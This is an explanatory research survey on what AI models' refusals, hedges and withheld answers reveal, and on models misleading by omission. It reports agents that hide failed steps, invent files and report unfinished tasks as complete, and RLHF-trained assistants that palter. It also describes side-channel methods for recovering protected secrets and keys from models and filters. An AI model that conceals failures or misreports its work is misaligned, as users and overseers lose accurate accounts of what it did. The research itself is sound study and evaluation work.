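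With two-digit secrets, the reconstruction was always right for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it was completely right 82% of the time for Opus, compared with a 1 in 10,000 chance for a random guess. These best-case results come from the most revealing kinds of request, and the reconstructing model knew the secret's length and had trained on output from the model being tested. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing, and for two of the eight models, reconstruction never did better than chance once the secret had four digits.

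Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to what they call suppression, in which a model told to protect a number writes it less often than it would by chance. Over many replies, the gap becomes noticeable. When the instructions also contained other numbers that needed no protection, only the protected one was recoverable. Models that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak, so it doesn't establish that smaller differences in suppression correspond to differences in leakage.

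The wording of the instruction strongly affected some models. With a terse one-line instruction, the reconstruction got 5% of Opus's digits right, no better than chance (10%). With a long, emphatic policy, it got 64% right. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini avoided the number under every wording. An operator who keeps stressing that a number is secret may therefore make it easier to find. Similarly, Holtzman and West's stronger instruction made most models steer away from the secret word.

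A model would avoid this kind of leak only if its replies were about equally likely whatever the secret was. Simulatable auditing places the same requirement on a database's refusals. If the secret is a short number, a developer could try to train the model to write it as often as any other number. The model would then occasionally write the secret by chance, and a check that searched replies for the secret would wrongly count this as a failure. The same check would pass a model that leaked the secret by never writing it. For secrets in ordinary language, nobody can list all the texts that would need to stay equally likely.

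In another test, closer to daily use, the researchers gave Opus a random selection of facts about a fictional user, such as health conditions and financial events, and asked it to do routine tasks. A trained classifier then judged whether Opus had received a particular fact. It identified the fact as present 32 percentage points more often when Opus had received it than when it hadn't. For a judge that looked only for explicit mentions, the difference was 6 points. The result covers one user profile and concerns only whether Opus had a given fact, not everything Opus knew.

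### Signs that knowledge is missing

Developers can also try unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it no longer produces chosen knowledge. A model without dangerous knowledge would have no dangerous answers to withhold. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, tested whether outsiders could detect unlearning. They made versions of four models (Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B) that had unlearned hazardous material on biosecurity and cybersecurity. They then trained a classifier to decide whether a response came from the original or the altered version.

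The experiments used two unlearning methods. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text by pushing it towards a fixed random pattern. NPO treats hazardous answers as bad examples and trains the model away from them. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on text from models altered with RMU. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Questions on the removed subjects | General-knowledge questions |
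|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 91% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 77% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% |

The high figures for the removed subjects are unsurprising, because RMU can make a model's answers incoherent. In one example, the altered Yi-34B answered a question about a biological attack with a string of broken phrases, but gave a normal answer about methods for grouping data. Incoherence on one subject from an otherwise fluent model has few explanations other than tampering, whereas an ordinary refusal could have many causes. The incoherence also reveals which subject somebody tampered with.

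The changes were subtler on unrelated questions, and the classifier did little better than chance for Zephyr. On everyday chat prompts, it was 68% accurate for Llama, 65% for Qwen and 87% for Yi. NPO was much easier to detect, with 99% to 100% accuracy on every kind of prompt, even for Zephyr. Chen and colleagues found that NPO had also made answers to unrelated questions worse, so the classifier was partly detecting this damage.

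These accuracies come from a test with equal numbers of original and altered responses. Suppose that only one model in twenty has undergone unlearning, and that the classifier errs at the same rate on original and altered models. If it flags a single general-knowledge answer from a model like Llama, the probability of unlearning rises from 5% to only about 16%. A flagged answer on a removed subject would raise it to 42%. More answers would help, but an outsider would also need a suitable classifier, and Chen and colleagues trained theirs on examples from both versions of the model. This comparison also doesn't establish that the signs are specific to unlearning, since other kinds of further training change a model's style too.

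Detection was almost perfect for all four models when classifiers had access to the numbers a model computes just before choosing each word. Even with these numbers, a classifier trained on Llama did about as well as guessing on the other three models (49% to 58%), while classifiers trained on the others scored between 75% and 99% on models they hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues also used the altered model's next-word probabilities to tell, with over 70% accuracy, whether a question fell within the removed subject.

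A model's incoherent output after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people recovered supposedly removed information, and they worry that attackers who could detect unlearning would know which models to target.

### Filters that confirm what they block

A separate filter that withholds a model's output can leak information even if the model doesn't. Language models memorise some passages of their training data and can reproduce them word for word. To prevent this, some developers added a filter that blocks any output that matches the training data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that users can then find out whether a passage was in the training data by seeing whether the filter blocks it.

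They tested the idea on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a filter of this kind. The filter blocked none of the sampled code that programmers had added to a public project after October 2021, which suggested that GitHub had last collected training data around then. Other OpenAI models of the time had the same cut-off. The method made several mistakes about older code, probably because the filter used approximate matching.

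A filter can even leak text that the model never learned. In a simulation, Debenedetti and colleagues added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the list of blocked passages without training the model on them. They recovered about 90% of the keys from the filter's behaviour, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. Training the model to protect privacy wouldn't have prevented this, because the keys were only in the filter's list.

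*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that a model retrained without certain passages could still complete some of them word for word. Reproducing a passage is therefore imperfect evidence that it was in the training data. A block by the filter is more direct evidence, because the filter checks the data itself, although the result depends on what the filter counts as a match.

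*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) treats reproducing a training text and revealing that the text was in the training data as two separate failures. A guarantee that limits what outsiders can infer about the data doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out a memorised passage. A filter that blocks copied text keeps the passage from appearing, but the block itself confirms that the passage was in the training data.

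Filters that check requests against users' past requests can also leak information. Some security filters reject a request if it closely resembles one that any user has sent before, because attackers often send many near-copies from different accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a filter on an image classifier, using 1,000 images treated as past user submissions and 1,000 that were not. The rejections distinguished the two groups without error. An AI service that pooled its users' histories to stop them from working together to piece together a secret could similarly reveal what other people had asked.

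## Experiments on what a model's hedges and "I don't know" reveal

People rely less on an answer that begins "I'm not sure, but". This helps them only if models write such phrases more often when they are unsure. "I don't know" raises the same problem, and the model may also be withholding an answer it knows.

### Measuring confidence separately from the wording

To test a hedge, researchers need a measure of the model's confidence that doesn't depend on the hedge. Suppose a model writes that a bridge "probably" opened in 1932. Researchers can ask the same question 20 more times in separate conversations. If 15 of the replies are compatible with 1932 and five contradict it, the researchers put the model's confidence at 0.75.

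Another measure uses the probabilities that a model computes for each possible next piece of text. If the answer is a year, the model was confident if nearly all the probability went to one year, such as "1932", rather than being spread over many. This measure can wrongly indicate doubt when the probability is split between two wordings of the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing.

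Neither method establishes when the bridge opened, and a model that gives the same wrong year every time counts as certain. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of calibration. A model's expressed confidence is factually calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, and faithfully calibrated if it matches the model's internal confidence. A reader mostly cares about the facts, but an unfaithful hedge doesn't even reveal the model's internal confidence.

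### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

A model could use "perhaps" quite differently from people and still be informative, as long as it did so consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They then measured the model's confidence in each sentence by repeated sampling and averaged the results for each hedging phrase. For example, if a model's sentences with "I think" had an average confidence of 0.7 on one set of questions, they took 0.7 as the meaning of "I think" for that model on those questions.

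The table shows how far these averages were from the model's confidence in new sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if a model's phrases had the same order, from least to most confident, for every set of questions.

| Model | Error on similar questions | Error on a different set of questions | Agreement in the order of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
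| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Someone who had learned what "probably" means in GPT-5's answers on one subject would misjudge its meaning by more than twice as much on another. This is partly because the meaning of a phrase shifts with difficulty. For GPT-5 and several other models, the same phrase went with higher confidence on question sets that the model answered correctly more often.

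The order of the phrases looks more stable, in large part because Liu and Cohan counted sentences with no hedge as one more phrase. When they left those sentences out, the agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So readers can learn something from the presence of a hedge, but much less from the choice between "probably" and "I think".

Gemini 3.1 Pro's small errors are less impressive than they look, because its phrases all went with similar levels of confidence. A reader could probably have predicted its confidence almost as well by ignoring the wording. Larger models generally used their phrases more consistently but distinguished less between them. When Liu and Cohan told four models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, the models' phrases became even harder to tell apart.

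Doubtful phrases may deserve more attention than confident ones. Liu and Cohan found that phrases that usually went with high confidence caused most of the mismatch between wording and confidence. They suggest that models may write these phrases automatically, while the more doubtful phrases reflect more genuine hedging.

### Reading a model's hedges as if a person had written them

Most readers don't know what each phrase means for each model, so they read it as if a person had written it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested how well this works. They drew on earlier psychological research to compile the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions, such as 0.5 for "toss-up" and 0.99 for "definite". They used these numbers to predict which answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 were wrong.

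The human scale predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. On science questions, GPT-4o's hedges predicted its errors better than token probabilities or semantic entropy did, but on school mathematics they did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues also found that models often write "possible" when they are much less uncertain than a person who chose that word would be.

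Predictions improved when each hedging phrase was given its own number, calculated from the model's record of right and wrong answers. Applying these numbers to a single reply predicted errors about as well as methods that need several replies. A company could do this for the model it deploys, but its customers would still see only a word like "possible", without the number.

Developers can also train models to hedge more faithfully. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. They gave extra weight to good examples in which the model had also correctly judged how faithful its scores were. Another model then turned the scores into suitable phrases. The extra weighting improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. Hedges from such a system would deserve more trust, but a reader can't tell from the word "probably" whether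 the system that wrote it was trained this way.

### How well "I don't know" tracks ignorance

A model's refusals are most useful when it declines exactly the questions it would get wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how close a model comes to this, called the Refusal Index. It is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it would answer wrongly. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

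A single reply doesn't reveal either probability, so Pan and colleagues ran each test in two passes. In the first, the model could refuse. In the second, they asked it the refused questions again and required an answer. They estimated the index from the number of right and wrong answers in each pass, using a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that assumes a particular form of dependence between the two probabilities.

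Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 310 of the other 600 wrong. When it has to answer the 400 it refused, it gets 330 wrong. Its index is then about 0.49, close to the average of 0.48 for the five models that Pan and colleagues compared on questions from Wikipedia.

In the same figures, the model refused 330 of the 640 questions it would get wrong and 70 of the 360 it would get right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.52/0.19, or about 2.7, which makes a refusal slightly weaker evidence than the bank employee's ratio of 3. A refusal raises the probability that the model would answer wrongly from 64% to about 83%.

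Refusals were less informative when the model had to work from documents. The average index fell to 0.32 when the documents didn't contain the answer and to 0.24 when they contradicted each other. At the refusal and error rates in the invented example, an index of 0.24 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. This is a problem for assistants that answer from a company's own files, because their users want to know when a record is missing.

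Telling models to be more cautious made them refuse more questions, but didn't make them much better at choosing which ones. Pan and colleagues gave five models instructions that ranged from bold to cautious. The refusal rates changed a lot, but for four of the five models the index changed by less than a fifth. More accurate models weren't necessarily better at choosing what to refuse either, since accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index among the study's 16 models. The developer mattered more, and Anthropic's Claude models had the highest scores. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

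A model can also say "I don't know" because of a cue in the question, such as a recent year. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. It refused 147 times, always on questions about events after its training cut-off, and nearly all of those questions named a year. On the 296 questions about earlier facts, it never refused and gave 156 wrong answers. Its "I don't know" was therefore mostly a sign that the question looked recent, and the fact that it answered a question was no evidence that it knew the answer.

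Kazei also suppressed the model's refusals by changing its internal state. The refusals mostly turned into wrong answers, so this model had rarely refused a question it could answer correctly.

### Telling "I don't know" from "I won't say"

A model that declines to give someone's phone number may not know it or may be protecting the person's privacy. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a model in each case in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In each set, one request was unanswerable, for example because it concerned a person who didn't exist, and another was answerable in principle but improper. A model could properly answer the other two.

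A model's internal state is a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer as the model processes a request. Son and colleagues subtracted the state for each answerable request from the state for the matching refusal, then averaged the differences to get one direction for refusals due to ignorance and another for refusals for safety. They did this for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and for versions of those models with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

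At the layer where the two directions were most similar, the cosine between them was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean no relation. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also classified 80% to 86% of the ignorance cases correctly. A classifier trained on the ignorance cases was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, compared with 50% for guessing.

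Signs of the specific reason for a refusal became prominent only in the last layers, where ignorance was associated with words such as "presently" and safety with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues describe this as committing to a refusal and then specifying the grounds. Pushing a model's internal state along the part specific to ignorance led it to discuss missing information more in its refusals, while pushing along the part specific to safety led it to discuss safety more.

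So a model's stated reason for refusing can change even when its knowledge stays the same. In normal use, though, the request determines which signals appear, so not every stated reason is arbitrary. Son and colleagues also chose clear-cut requests, keeping only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended. A borderline medical question, for example, could produce a more muddled explanation.

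Models also represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In one experiment, researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. When they pushed the models' internal state in the direction associated with harmfulness, the answer tended to change from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it in the direction associated with refusal mostly left the answer at "No", even though the same push made models decline ordinary requests. A model may therefore refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless.

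A model can produce any of these signals without having the answer. If it refuses requests for private phone numbers equally often whether or not it has memorised them, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of memorisation. A safety refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the answer. The evidence is stronger only if the answer affects whether the model refuses, as with the models that declined only when a text contained part of their secret code.

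### Hinting without giving the secret away

Sometimes a speaker has good reason to be vague. In the party game The Chameleon, all players see a list of words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret. Each player in turn gives a one-word hint, which the chameleon has to bluff, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if they pick the wrong player, and can still win after being caught by guessing the secret word. The other players' hints should therefore show that they know the word without helping the chameleon guess it.

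*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) works out what different strategies can achieve. If the hints reveal too much, the chameleon almost always guesses the word, and adding players makes this worse. If the hints reveal almost nothing, the other players can do little better than pick a suspect at random. With four players and 16 words, a team that gave empty hints and always voted for the first player would win 1/4 × 15/16 of its games, or 23%.

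A team can do better by narrowing the list gradually. Suppose there are 15 words and the players may name whole groups of them. The first player names 12 words that include the secret, the next names nine of those 12, and so on down to three. The chameleon also has to remove three words on its turn, but it doesn't know the secret, so it may remove it and expose itself. If it does, it knows only that the secret was one of those three words. By Karabag and colleagues' formula, this team would win at least 33% of its games.

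Karabag and colleagues then had models play 100 four-player games against a chameleon run by the same model.

| Model | Team identified the chameleon | Identified chameleon guessed the word | Team won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

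Every team did worse than it would have done with empty hints. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 23% assumes that the team agreed beforehand how to vote, and these teams hadn't. But they still identified the chameleon more often than chance, and lost mainly because their hints had given the word away. With GPT-4.1, the first hint alone let the chameleon guess the word about 85% of the time, compared with 6% for a blind guess.

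GPT-5's perfect guessing record partly reflects its skill as a chameleon. When GPT-5 played the chameleon against every team, it guessed the word in 82% to 83% of the games in which Llama or Gemini had identified it, and in 91% to 100% of those in which another team had. All the teams gave away too much, though some gave away more than others.

Telling the models to be cryptic reduced the Llama chameleon's success at guessing from 86% to 68%, but the Llama team then identified the chameleon only half as often. Qwen's results hardly changed. Altering the models' internal states directly made the hints vaguer and raised the winning rates to 11% for Llama and 18% for Qwen, still below 23%. These models were poor at being vague on purpose, so their attempts to protect a secret were often good evidence of what it was.

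### Recognising strategic vagueness

Strategic vagueness is easier to describe than to identify in a reply. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) define it in *Unknown Unknowns* as answering a complex or controversial question with ambiguous or overly cautious language to preserve deniability and avoid accountability. Their examples include "some experts believe" and "it depends". To test whether anyone could recognise it, they had two small models answer questions on certain topics evasively and all other questions normally.

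Three human annotators agreed only moderately about which replies were strategically vague, with a kappa of 0.59 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their majority vote corrected individual errors and was right for all 40 replies in the sample.

Models that judged the replies varied much more. Srivastav and colleagues described strategic vagueness to the judge in one test, and in the other asked only whether a reply contained any hidden manipulation.

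| Judge | Vague replies missed, with description | Vague replies missed, without description | Normal replies wrongly flagged, without description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 12% | 12% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 96% | 1% |
| o3 | 51% | 100% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | over 99% | 0% |

Some judges may have detected the vagueness without classifying it as manipulation. Without a description, Claude Opus 4 flagged most of the vague replies as suspicious, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the normal ones.

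The test was also easier than real life. Every vague reply came from a model set up to be evasive, and the other replies were ordinary answers. A judge could do well by flagging anything vague, without having to distinguish evasion from a lack of knowledge.

A hedge's wording alone may not show whether it is genuine. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes genuine hedges, which tie a claim to some evidence, from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds uncertain. It counts "some studies suggest" as genuine, but Srivastav and colleagues use a reply full of that phrase to illustrate strategic vagueness. Bakhshi found twice as much performed hesitancy in 75 essays by models as in essays by people. However, the prompts told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which could explain some of the difference.

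### One vague reply with three possible causes

Suppose a prospective tenant asks a letting agency's assistant what a flat's heating will cost in winter, and it replies, "It may depend on several factors." This is true, but the assistant could have said it for different reasons. It may have no heating bills for the building (ignorance). The agency may have told it never to estimate costs for any flat (policy). Or it may have last winter's high bills for this flat and an instruction to avoid the subject (evasion).

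A better follow-up is to ask, in several separate conversations, what the tenants of this flat and of the others in the building paid for heating last January. Asking "Which factors?" won't help much, because insulation and the weather are good answers in all three cases. An assistant without records will tend to say it has none, or give figures that change each time. One under a general ban will decline for every flat. One that is being evasive will often give consistent figures for the other flats and stay vague about hers.

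Before asking, she might put the probabilities at 60% for ignorance, 30% for policy and 10% for evasion. The table gives invented probabilities for each response.

| Cause | No records or changing figures | Declines for every flat | Steady figures for the other flats only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Policy | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Evasion | 5% | 35% | 60% |

If the assistant has no records or its figures keep changing, the probability that it doesn't know the answer rises to 96%. If it declines to answer for every flat, policy becomes the most likely cause, at 81%. The probability of evasion stays at about 10%, because an agency with something to hide might also impose a general ban.

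If it gives steady figures for every flat except hers, the probability of evasion rises from 10% to 36%. Ignorance is still more likely, at 55%, because the agency may have no bill if the last tenant paid the energy company directly. She could ask that tenant what the energy bills were.

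## Experiments on models that mislead by leaving things out

A vague reply such as "It may depend on several factors" at least gives the tenant a reason to ask again. A reply full of specific, true statements may give her none. Suppose the agency also sells flats, and its assistant has a surveyor's report from March that found damp behind a bedroom wall. A buyer asks what condition the walls are in. Any of these replies could mislead her:

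- "The walls are dry." This is a lie.
- "The walls are brick, with plaster on the inside." This is an omission.
- "The owner repainted every room in April. Twelve people have viewed the flat since then, and none of them mentioned damp." This is paltering.

Only the lie contains a false sentence. The omission and the paltering both leave out the survey. If the buyer hears about brick and plaster (the omission), she may notice that she still doesn't know whether the walls are damp, but if she hears about the paint and the twelve visitors (the paltering), she thinks she knows.

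Researchers have mostly tested models for false statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and found that all of them tested for made-up content but only 18% tested for omissions. Omissions can include failing to mention something that influenced the model's answer. Only three benchmarks touched on true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication, as paltering does. Researchers can check a false statement against the facts, but to test for an omission they must first decide what the reply should have contained.

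People can dispute that decision, so a study that calls an omission deceptive has to show that the model had the fact, that the fact mattered to the person's choice, and that leaving it out was likely to give that person a false belief. If the buyer had asked only when she could view the flat, a reply that didn't mention the survey wouldn't have led her to think that the walls were dry.

### Six facts and a goal

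The simplest way to ensure that a model has the facts is to supply them. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) did this with 160 scenarios in which somebody has to make a decision, in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario came with six facts, three in favour of what an institution wanted and three against. A model summarised the same facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once with a role and a goal. For example, it might be an enrolment specialist whose programme wanted more families to join an insurance plan. The instructions never told it to hide or soften anything.

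The 12 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately, left out very little. On average, their summaries included 99.6% of the adverse facts when the models had no goal and 98.5% when they had one. The order and wording of the facts changed much more.

| Model | Adverse facts included, no goal | Adverse facts included, with goal | Increase in favourable facts coming first | Shift towards favourable wording |
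|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 99.8% | 99.4% | 4 points | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 6 points | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 95.8% | 9 points | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 97.7% | 10 points | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 32B, no reasoning | 100.0% | 98.8% | 13 points | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek v4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.1% | 17 points | 0.30 |

To measure order, Giannouris and colleagues paired each favourable fact with each adverse one and counted how often the favourable fact came first. To measure wording, they had another model score each statement as 1 if it favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. A shift of 0.2 is equivalent to one statement in five changing from neutral to favourable. The scoring model was small, but its scores matched the researchers' in 79 of 100 cases.

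In one neutral summary, the model listed the insurance plan's annual out-of-pocket maximum as $8,900. When given the enrolment goal, it wrote "just $8,900" and described the plan's lack of coverage outside its network, except in emergencies, as an "emergency safety net".

The changes also varied with the type of goal. They were largest in media, workplace and finance scenarios, where typical goals were to increase trust, to get staff to accept a change or to sell a financial product. In legal scenarios, they were close to zero for most models. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that legal topics prompt models to write more cautiously.

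The experiment gave the models little reason to omit anything, because six short facts fit easily into a summary. A model summarising sixty facts would have to leave some out, and a goal might then affect which ones it kept.

Omissions were rare but informative. An adverse fact was missing 1.5% of the time when the model had a goal and 0.4% of the time when it didn't, so a missing adverse fact is evidence of a goal, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. For a missing favourable fact, the ratio is only 1.7. But someone who reads only the summary can't use these ratios, because without the list of six facts she can't tell that one is missing.

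Two people compared pairs of summaries against all six facts to check whether the changes were misleading. In 56% of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the largest changes, they picked the version with a goal as the one that gave a better impression than the facts justified. They did so in 14% of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the smallest changes.

A company that wants balanced summaries can improve them with a better instruction. Giannouris and colleagues told two small models to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any. The shift in wording fell from 0.18 to 0.07 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.23 to 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, even though both still had the goal.

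### Training for satisfied customers

A model can also learn to mislead from people's ratings. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean talk that is indifferent to the truth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for several kinds of it, including paltering and weasel words (vague qualifiers, such as "many experts say", that avoid a firm claim). They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

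In the main test, the models played a shop's assistant. The customer could see only the prices of three products and asked which of them had a particular feature. The assistant had a list of features, which was sometimes incomplete.

After the training, paltering rose by 57.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. The increases were smaller in a test with 100 kinds of assistant (7.9% and 9.9%) and on political questions (4.1% and 9.8%). Liang and colleagues don't specify whether these increases are relative or absolute, but they are probably in percentage points, because the charts plot the share of replies that contained each kind of language.

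In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust. Before the training, the assistant named the two machines that had one and said the cheaper one cost $302. After the training, it recommended a $268 machine that "may meet your requirement" and praised its price and bagless design. It left out that its list didn't specify this machine's filter. It also mentioned the $302 machine, but not that this one certainly had a HEPA filter.

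The training also made Llama-3-8b much less likely to admit ignorance. When the list didn't specify the feature, the model acknowledged this 62% of the time before the training and 10% afterwards, when it usually claimed instead that the product had the feature. Its internal estimates of whether the product had the feature changed much less than its claims did, so the training seems to have made it less likely to report its estimates, rather than more confused.

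As a result, customers could learn less from a definite answer. Before the training, such an answer was some evidence that the assistant had the information, because it often admitted when it didn't. Afterwards, it gave a definite answer almost as often without the information as with it.

Paltering also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each of four kinds of language reduced the value that customers got from their choices. After the training, the loss associated with paltering nearly doubled and became the largest of the four, while weasel words no longer had a significant effect.

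Paltering is difficult to identify. When ten people judged each of 30 conversations, they agreed on paltering only slightly more often than chance (an alpha of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This isn't very surprising, because they couldn't see the assistant's private information. The figures for paltering come from an AI judge, which agreed with the majority of these people in 70% of cases.

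The two Llama models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models still adapt their summaries to an institution's goal, as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 did in an experiment by Giannouris and colleagues. But that experiment varied the models' instructions, not their training, so it can't show whether training on human ratings still has the same effect.

### Agents that report on their own work

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. The user usually sees only the agent's final report, so they may not notice a failure that the report leaves out.

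Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as asked. The title refers to employees who hide bad news from their bosses. An honest agent would have reported the problem, but the agents often didn't.

| What went wrong | Agents that didn't report it | What some of them did instead |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for opening a file was broken | 62.5% | Answered the question anyway |
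| The file didn't contain the answer | 76% | Answered the question anyway |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | 72% | 22% made up a file and saved it |
| The file to download didn't exist | 61% | 45% made up a file and saved it |

In a fifth kind of task, the agent couldn't open the right file, but a readable one with a similar name was in the same folder. In 54% of cases, the agent answered from the wrong file without mentioning the switch. This is close to paltering, because the figures did come from a file, but the user would assume it was the one she had named.

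Agents failed to report a missing download far more often than they forged the file. But they seldom stopped at omission, because those that hadn't reported the problem nearly always made up an answer when the next question depended on the file's contents.

These figures suggest how much a report that mentions no problem should reassure a user. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent can't open a file. If it leaves such failures out of its report 62.5% of the time, a report that mentions no problem lowers the probability of a failure only to 6.5%. The probability would fall to 3% for GPT-4.1, which left failures out 27.5% of the time, but would hardly change for Kimi-K2, which left them out 97.5% of the time.

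A user's instructions can make a model less likely to report problems. Guo and colleagues found that three models reported problems more often when they didn't have to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice. For GLM-4.5, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 52.5%. A multiple-choice answer has no obvious place to mention that a file wouldn't open. Telling the three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but they still didn't report the problem in 25% to 50% of cases.

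In these tests, unreported failures and invented answers often occurred together. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated the two more clearly in *AgentDecept*. They gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or updating a playlist. Each task involved pressure, for example a corrupted file, a limit on searches or a notice that threatened the agent's future use. Gemini 3.8 Flash then judged each agent by comparing what it told the user with the record of what it had done.

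The judge looked for three kinds of deception:

- Falsification is an explicit claim that the record contradicts.
- Concealment is leaving out an important fact that the agent already had, in a report that implies it is complete or that ought to disclose the fact.
- Equivocation is evasive or downplaying language about a problem that the agent had already observed.

The definition of concealment largely overlaps with the three conditions for a deceptive omission. Zhang and colleagues also accounted for timing, so if a tool returned an error at one step, they counted the agent as having that information only from the next step.

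| Model | Runs with a verdict | Falsification | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 459 | 19.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 468 | 13.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 466 | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 414 | 11.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 465 | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 466 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 465 | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 405 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 472 | 0% | 0% |

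Across all nine models, the judge found falsification in 343 runs, concealment in 69 and equivocation in two. In one case of concealment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It added the new songs but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future use. It then marked the task as complete and reported only the additions.

These rates are much lower than those Guo and colleagues found, but the difference doesn't show that models have improved. The models are newer, but agents could also still finish many of these tasks, whereas the earlier ones were impossible to complete as asked. The judge may also have missed some concealment, because it had to notice that something the agent saw early on was missing from a report written many steps later.

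### Why omissions are hard to notice

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find missing text. Each model received a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and was asked which lines were missing. An ordinary file-comparison program can do this without error. The best of 14 models averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalised both missed lines and wrongly listed ones.

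Inserted text was much easier to find than deleted text. When Fu and colleagues added lines from Harry Potter to poems, the three models they tested found nearly all of the added lines. The same models scored 57% lower on average when they had to find deletions.

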